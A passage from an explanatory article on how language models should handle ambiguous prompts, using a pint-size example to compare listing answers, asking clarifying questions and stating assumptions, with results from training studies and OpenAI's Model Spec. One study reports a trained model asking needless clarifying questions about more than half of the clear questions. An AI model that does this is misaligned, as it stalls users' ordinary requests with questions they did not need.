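All the figures are calibration errors, so lower is better. Training with confidences worked very well on diagnosis and helped on programming, though an error of 0.26 is still large. It barely helped with missing context, where the top answer was much worse calibrated than under single-answer RLCR. The model's confidences tended to add up to 100%, although its lists contained the right answer less than 30% of the time, and training didn't change this. On the pint question a total of 100% would be harmless, because either 16 or 20 is right for everyone. But when the model has no basis for an answer and lists three poor guesses, a total of 100% implies that one of them must be right.

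A calibrated list can leave out what the user needs. "16 (60%), 20 (40%)" earns the best possible reward for a two-item list, but someone in Leeds still has to find out which number is the British one. Adding the label "in the UK" would not increase the reward. An unlabelled list can be enough for a doctor, who can order a test to choose between two possible diagnoses, but a person asking about pints needs the labels.

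### What a question is worth

Asking for the country raises the chance of a right answer from 0.6 to 1. In general, the most that a question can be worth is the expected reward of a model that learns the state before it answers, minus the expected reward of the best reply without that knowledge:

$$\sum_s P(s \mid x)\,\max_a r(s,a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, r(s,a).$$

For the pint question this is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so asking is better if the trouble it causes the user is worth less than 0.4 of a right answer. If 99% of askers were American, asking would gain only 0.01. Some users will leave instead of replying. If leaving counts as a failure, asking beats a bare "16" as long as more than 60% of users reply. The question also has to separate the two groups. "Do you need an exact figure?" would gain nothing, because Americans and Britons would answer it the same way.

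If the reward is given after a single reply, asking a question is always worse than answering "16", because the question scores 0 and "16" scores 0.6 on average. If the reward covers the whole conversation but is discounted for each turn of delay, a model that asks receives a reward equal to the discount factor, while a model that answers straight away receives 0.6 on average, so asking is better whenever the discount factor is above 0.6. Ordinary RLVR corresponds to a discount factor of 0.

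In the language of POMDPs, a question is an action that gathers information. An agent in the two-state problem can manage with one bit of memory because its own last action shows where it is. Memory alone doesn't help with the pint question, because nothing in the conversation yet depends on the user's country, so the model has to ask. Once the user has written "Leeds", the text of the conversation serves as the memory, and the input is no longer aliased. The best policy is deterministic at each step. The model asks first, then answers 16 to Americans and 20 to Britons.

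### Scoring a reply by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, blame the way developers collect human preferences for the scarcity of such questions. Raters usually compare the next reply only, and a complete answer that presumes one reading can look better than a question that hasn't led anywhere yet. Their alternative scores a reply one exchange later:

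1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users, one for each answer that annotators have recorded, reply to each question.
3. The model answers each user in the light of that reply.
4. Each question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share whose answer it matches.
5. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins. The trainer then uses DPO to make the winning replies more likely.

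On the pint question, asking would score 1. A direct "16" would score 0.5, not 0.6, because the method simulates one user per answer, however common each kind of user is. Asking would therefore score higher even if 99% of real askers were American. The rule for ties discourages questions that change nothing, but it does almost nothing to discourage a question that helps one user in a hundred.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 788 clear and 1,172 ambiguous search questions, using three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The scores are F1, which combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it found, on a scale of 0 to 100. These are the results for Llama 3:

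| Behaviour and training | Replies per question | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 1 | 31.2 | 19.2 |
| Always asks, supervised training only | 2 | 37.6 | 26.5 |
| Always asks, plus an ordinary reward model | 2 | 36.2 | 26.7 |
| Always asks, plus scores from the later answers | 2 | 42.9 | 31.7 |
| Chooses, plus scores from the later answers | 1.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 |

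The third and fourth rows differ only in how the trainer ranked the questions. Ranking them with an ordinary reward model, trained on preferences over single replies, was no better overall than supervised training alone. Ranking them by the answers they led to added 5.6 points over all questions, and 4.5 and 4.4 points for the other two base models. This is good evidence that a reward can't identify useful questions unless it accounts for what happens after they are asked.

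Asking helped a surprising amount on questions that annotators considered clear. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer even when nothing is ambiguous. But GPT-4 played the user and had access to the intended answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained this answer word for word, though other replies could still hint at it. A real person asking a factual question can't give such hints, so the gains with real users may be smaller. The best results also came from using one model to ask and another to answer, and merging the two lowered performance by 2 to 4 points.

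*CollabLLM* (2025) extends the idea beyond one exchange. It simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply, scores the simulated conversations against the user's goal, and trains the model to prefer replies with a higher expected score. The paper calls this score a multiturn-aware reward.

How well this works for an ambiguous prompt depends on what the simulated user knows. Suppose the model answers 16 and a simulated Briton objects because the right answer is in their script. The model corrects itself, and the conversation ends well. Guessing this way takes 1.4 replies on average, whereas asking first always takes two, so a reward that penalized length would favour guessing. But a real Briton who had to ask how big a pint is would probably accept the 16, and the conversation would look just as successful.

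*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes CIGAsk, a method that rewards questions directly during multi-turn GRPO training. It combines a reward for the information a question yields with a bonus that depends on whether the prompt is ambiguous. The model asked useful questions but seldom when trained with the information reward alone. Training with only the bonus led it to catch more of the ambiguous prompts but ask less productive questions. With both, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.795 on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial reports, the best result so far.

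The bonus requires every training prompt to be labelled ambiguous or unambiguous, and the paper warns that a model trained this way picks up its annotators' judgement. For example, an annotator in Ohio might well label the pint question unambiguous. The training also assumes a simulated user who cooperates and answers accurately, and it is untested on models with more than 9 billion parameters.

### Noticing that a prompt is ambiguous

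A model can only ask at the right time if it can tell which prompts need a question. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways for a Llama 2 model to decide, and reported how often each method answered directly and how often its decision matched the annotators' labels. Together with the mix of clear and ambiguous questions in the test, these figures imply roughly the following rates of asking:

| How the model decides | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
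|---|---|---|
| A prompt tells it to reason about ambiguity first | 62% | 70% |
| Training on the later answers | 58% | 53% |
| A separately trained classifier | 61% | 44% |

The prompted model asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. The model trained on later answers was only slightly better than chance at matching the labels, and it asked a needless clarifying question about more than half of the clear questions. But it produced slightly better final answers than the classifier (24.3 against 23.9), so matching the labels isn't quite the same as asking when it helps. For example, asking doesn't help if the model wouldn't know the answer whatever the user replied.

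Llama 2 dates from 2023. Current models are far more capable, but they still tend to ask too little. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying behaviour as "scarce in practice". Goloburda and colleagues found that models settled on one reading of an ambiguous question and almost never asked which one was meant. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, models that could ask before committing still identified the intended task much less often than people did. This suggests that, besides permission to ask, models need to choose good questions and use the replies.

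### Listing, asking or assuming openly

A model can also pick one reading and state it, as in "16, assuming you mean a US pint." A Briton who reads this knows that the number doesn't apply and can ask again. Stating the assumption removes the main danger of a bare "16", which is that 40% of askers leave with the wrong number and no warning.

Which reply is best depends on how long the answer is and how much trouble another exchange causes. Suppose that each full answer costs $w$ to write and read, and that each extra message from the user costs $c$. Giving both answers costs $2w$. Asking costs $c + w$. Assuming the American reading openly costs $w$, plus another $c + w$ for the 40% who have to correct it. The table shows the average cost in three cases:

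| Reply | Short answer ($w = 1$, $c = 10$) | Medium answer ($w = 1$, $c = 1$) | Long answer ($w = 10$, $c = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Ask first | 11.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Assume openly | 5.4 | 1.8 | 14.4 |

Pint sizes are short answers, so the model should give both. If someone asks for a tenancy agreement without naming the country, writing two complete agreements would be wasteful, so the model should ask. Between these cases, it should answer and state its assumption. If the more likely reading has probability $p$, this is best when $c/w$ lies between $(1-p)/p$ and $p/(1-p)$. That range is narrow for a 60/40 split, from 0.67 to 1.5, but runs from about 0.01 to 99 for a 99/1 split, so a model that is nearly sure what someone means should almost always answer and mention its assumption.

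Asking becomes more attractive as the number of readings grows, because the penalty for listing $n$ answers is $nw$, while the penalty for a good question stays at $c + w$. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest that giving several answers may suit questions with only a few readings. On their ambiguous questions, which had 3.7 answers on average, Llama 3 scored 31.7 when it asked and 20.2 when it listed its most frequent sampled answers, matching the number the question had. Nobody had trained it to write lists, however, so the comparison favours asking.

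The calculation assumes that a user can easily correct a wrong guess. An agent that transfers money to the wrong account may not get it back, so it can be worth asking first even when one reading is very likely.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, leads to similar choices on unclear requests. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked the model for "a robust answer or a safe guess" if possible, with stated assumptions and clarifying questions "as appropriate". For the pint question, a robust answer would give both sizes. OpenAI also wanted models to avoid trivial questions and to assume that users have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person. A model that applied that assumption too readily would give everyone the American pint.

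The rules are stricter when a model acts on someone's behalf. If the user's goals are unclear, the model should minimize the expected harm from mistakes that can't be undone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help deleting old promotional emails and unsubscribing from unread newsletters. In the recommended reply, the model offers to archive the emails instead, and to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

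OpenAI has since revised the document, and published a reorganized version on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier version and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. By that account, a model that faces an ambiguous question should now cover all the possibilities if it can, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a new section on memories and other context requires the model to disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive. For example, an agent may pay bills automatically but should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

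Stored memories can sometimes make a clarifying question unnecessary. A note from an earlier conversation that the user lives in Leeds would usually show which pint they mean. But under the new section, models should also weigh the benefit of using such a note against the risk that it is out of date or that they misread it. Someone in Leeds may be following an American recipe, and the answer "20, since you're in the UK" would let them notice the mistake.

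Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. That emphasis presumably gives Claude more discretion over when to ask what was meant.

Written guidance of either kind has an effect only if training supports it. A model rewarded for giving one short answer will answer 16, even if its developer's rules call for both sizes. *Diverging Preferences* found that language models used as judges penalized replies that asked for clarification, so a trainer who relied on such judges would also be working against the rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec and is testing new ways to train them on its values.
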